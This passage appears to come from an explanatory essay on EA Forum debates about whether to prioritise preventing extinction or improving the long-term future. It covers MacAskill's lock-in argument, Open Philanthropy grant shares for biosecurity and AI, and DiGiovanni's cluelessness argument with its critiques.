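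Much of the argument was about whether it is easier to prevent extinction or to improve the future. Several voters thought a better future mattered more but saw little they could do to bring it about. Mogensen added that extinction is permanent, while changes in values or institutions may fade long before they affect distant galaxies. MacAskill replied that some might not fade. AI could enforce a set of institutions indefinitely, or whoever first held a star system might be able to defend it forever. He thought this kind of lock-in was quite a bit more likely this century than extinction, but Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction was at least as likely.

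MacAskill also argued that other people will pay to prevent extinction. The US government values a life at about $10 million when it decides how much to spend on safety, so reducing by 0.1 percentage points the risk of a catastrophe that would kill every American would be worth over $1 trillion. He didn't expect anyone to spend that much. Critics answered that officials designed the figure for much smaller decisions, and that governments spend far more per life on some dangers than on others. The lack of interest in improving a misaligned AI's future might mean that nobody can improve it, but MacAskill pointed out that a decade earlier he had been just as sceptical about work on AI takeover, which dozens of organisations now do.

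Tremlett preferred work on preventing extinction partly from distrust of anyone's vision of the future, since visions that seemed fine a century ago often look bad today. Kenneth Diao replied that this argument undermines itself, because if we expect people to keep getting the future wrong, we have less reason to want there to be a future. Tremlett's caution makes most sense if survivors can correct their mistakes, which the argument from option value also assumes.

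Some people objected to the debate itself. jackva argued in *jackva's quick takes* that few projects can be predicted to serve one aim and not the other, and that publicly weighing extinction against other losses alienates potential allies. Funding categories show how hard it is to separate projects by aim. By Riché's count, Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants for biosecurity came to 22% of its grants for AI risk. But 15.7% of its total grants went to building the general field of catastrophic-risk work, and about half of those were specifically for AI safety. If we add that half to AI, the ratio falls to about 15%. If we then count the other half as work on other risks, it rises to about 45%.

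If the right budget for a cause were proportional to its importance, Riché's three-quarters cut would lower biosecurity's share of grants from 4% to 1%. If we also count biosecurity's effect on smaller catastrophes, as estimated above, the share would fall only to 2%. Neither figure accounts for the lives that biosecurity could save today.

### Whether there is a sign to find

David Mathers's entire answer in the debate was "I genuinely have no idea". Anthony DiGiovanni called this the most honest answer for an impartial altruist, meaning someone who wants to do the most good for everyone, wherever and whenever they live. DiGiovanni has since developed a general argument for it. The problem is unawareness, which means that we picture many consequences of our actions only vaguely and haven't thought of others at all. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, sets out three premises:

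- To prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, we need reason to expect that an ideal reasoner with our evidence would give it a higher expected value.
- If we understand the consequences too vaguely, we have no reason to expect that its value would be higher, lower or the same.
- We do understand them that vaguely, for every pair of actions.

It follows that impartial altruism gives nobody a reason to prefer preventing extinction to leaving it alone, or the reverse.

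DiGiovanni challenges the usual way of handling a range of estimates, which is to give each possibility a probability and take the average. Riché's guesses about other civilisations, for example, put the value of preventing extinction anywhere from −0.45 to 0.53. Suppose one reasonable set of probabilities gives an average of 0.10 and another gives −0.05. If the evidence favours neither set, DiGiovanni thinks it would be arbitrary to choose one or to average the two. The expected value is then the whole interval from −0.05 to 0.10, which has no single sign. Philosophers call beliefs of this kind imprecise probabilities.

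A value whose sign is indeterminate is different from a value of exactly zero. If preventing extinction were worth exactly zero, a bonus of 0.01 would make it worth doing. But if its value is the interval from −0.05 to 0.10, adding 0.01 gives −0.04 to 0.11, which still includes both negative and positive values. In *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025), one strategy is better than another only if it is better under every reasonable way of filling in the details.

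Some comparisons seem to pass this test. In Riché's model, turning a misaligned AI into an aligned one is worth 1, whatever other civilisations would do. DiGiovanni replies that we are also unsure whether real projects would make that outcome more likely, and that people keep discovering considerations that reverse earlier conclusions. The possibility of other civilisations is one such consideration, and nobody knows how many more are still undiscovered.

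DiGiovanni rejects the common reply that the effects we haven't thought of cancel out because we have no idea which way they point. He argues that having no idea is different from having evidence of an exact balance, and that each new discovery would also change what we should expect of the remaining ones. In a comment on the article, Robi Rahman called this good news because we could then correct our estimates in the direction the discoveries pointed. But DiGiovanni thinks the discoveries point in several directions and that we don't know how to weigh them against each other.

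Others argue that we have to choose anyway, so we should use our best guess. People forecast difficult political events better than chance, and perhaps they can do the same for the far future. But forecasters can check their political predictions and learn from them, whereas nobody has seen how any decision affected a galaxy. That makes a best guess less trustworthy, but it doesn't show that the guess is worthless.

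Ngo's harder objection to DiGiovanni is that we never know all the consequences of ordinary decisions either. If vague knowledge makes us clueless about spreading to other galaxies, it might also make us clueless about crossing the road. DiGiovanni answers that we understand roads well enough that different reasonable ways of filling in the gaps lead to the same choice. In principle, this separates the cases where we are clueless from those where we aren't, but people still have to judge which ways of filling in the gaps are reasonable. Someone who excludes enough of the stranger possibilities can get a definite answer about preventing extinction too.

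The Forum devoted a week in August 2026 to replies, called *Cluelessness Critiques Week*. *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) reports that the accompanying competition drew 76 essays. Elliott Thornley's winning essay tests the argument by adding more actions, and mixtures of actions, to the choice. Magnus Vinding, one of the two runners-up, proposed that reasons can justify an action to different degrees. According to *Results*, the three judges saw some promise in the winning approaches but had not significantly changed their minds. DiGiovanni was one of the judges, so their reaction is weak evidence that the replies fail.

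The right response depends on where the argument goes wrong. Someone who trusts best guesses should keep refining estimates like Riché's and include every consideration they can. Someone who sets aside the effects they can't assess should probably favour work with benefits they can see, such as preventing a pandemic, which would save living people whatever happened in space later. DiGiovanni objects that the choice of which effects to set aside is arbitrary. Saving money or doing research until we know more isn't clearly safe either, because we can't foresee how later people would use what we left them.

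Even promoting wisdom and cooperation might backfire, for instance by encouraging AIs to rush into commitments before their rivals do. Elias Schmied, another commenter, doubted that such risks could outweigh the obvious benefits. Someone who accepts DiGiovanni's whole argument can still be guided by honesty, compassion and the rule against killing, because his conclusion applies only to reasons that depend on total consequences.
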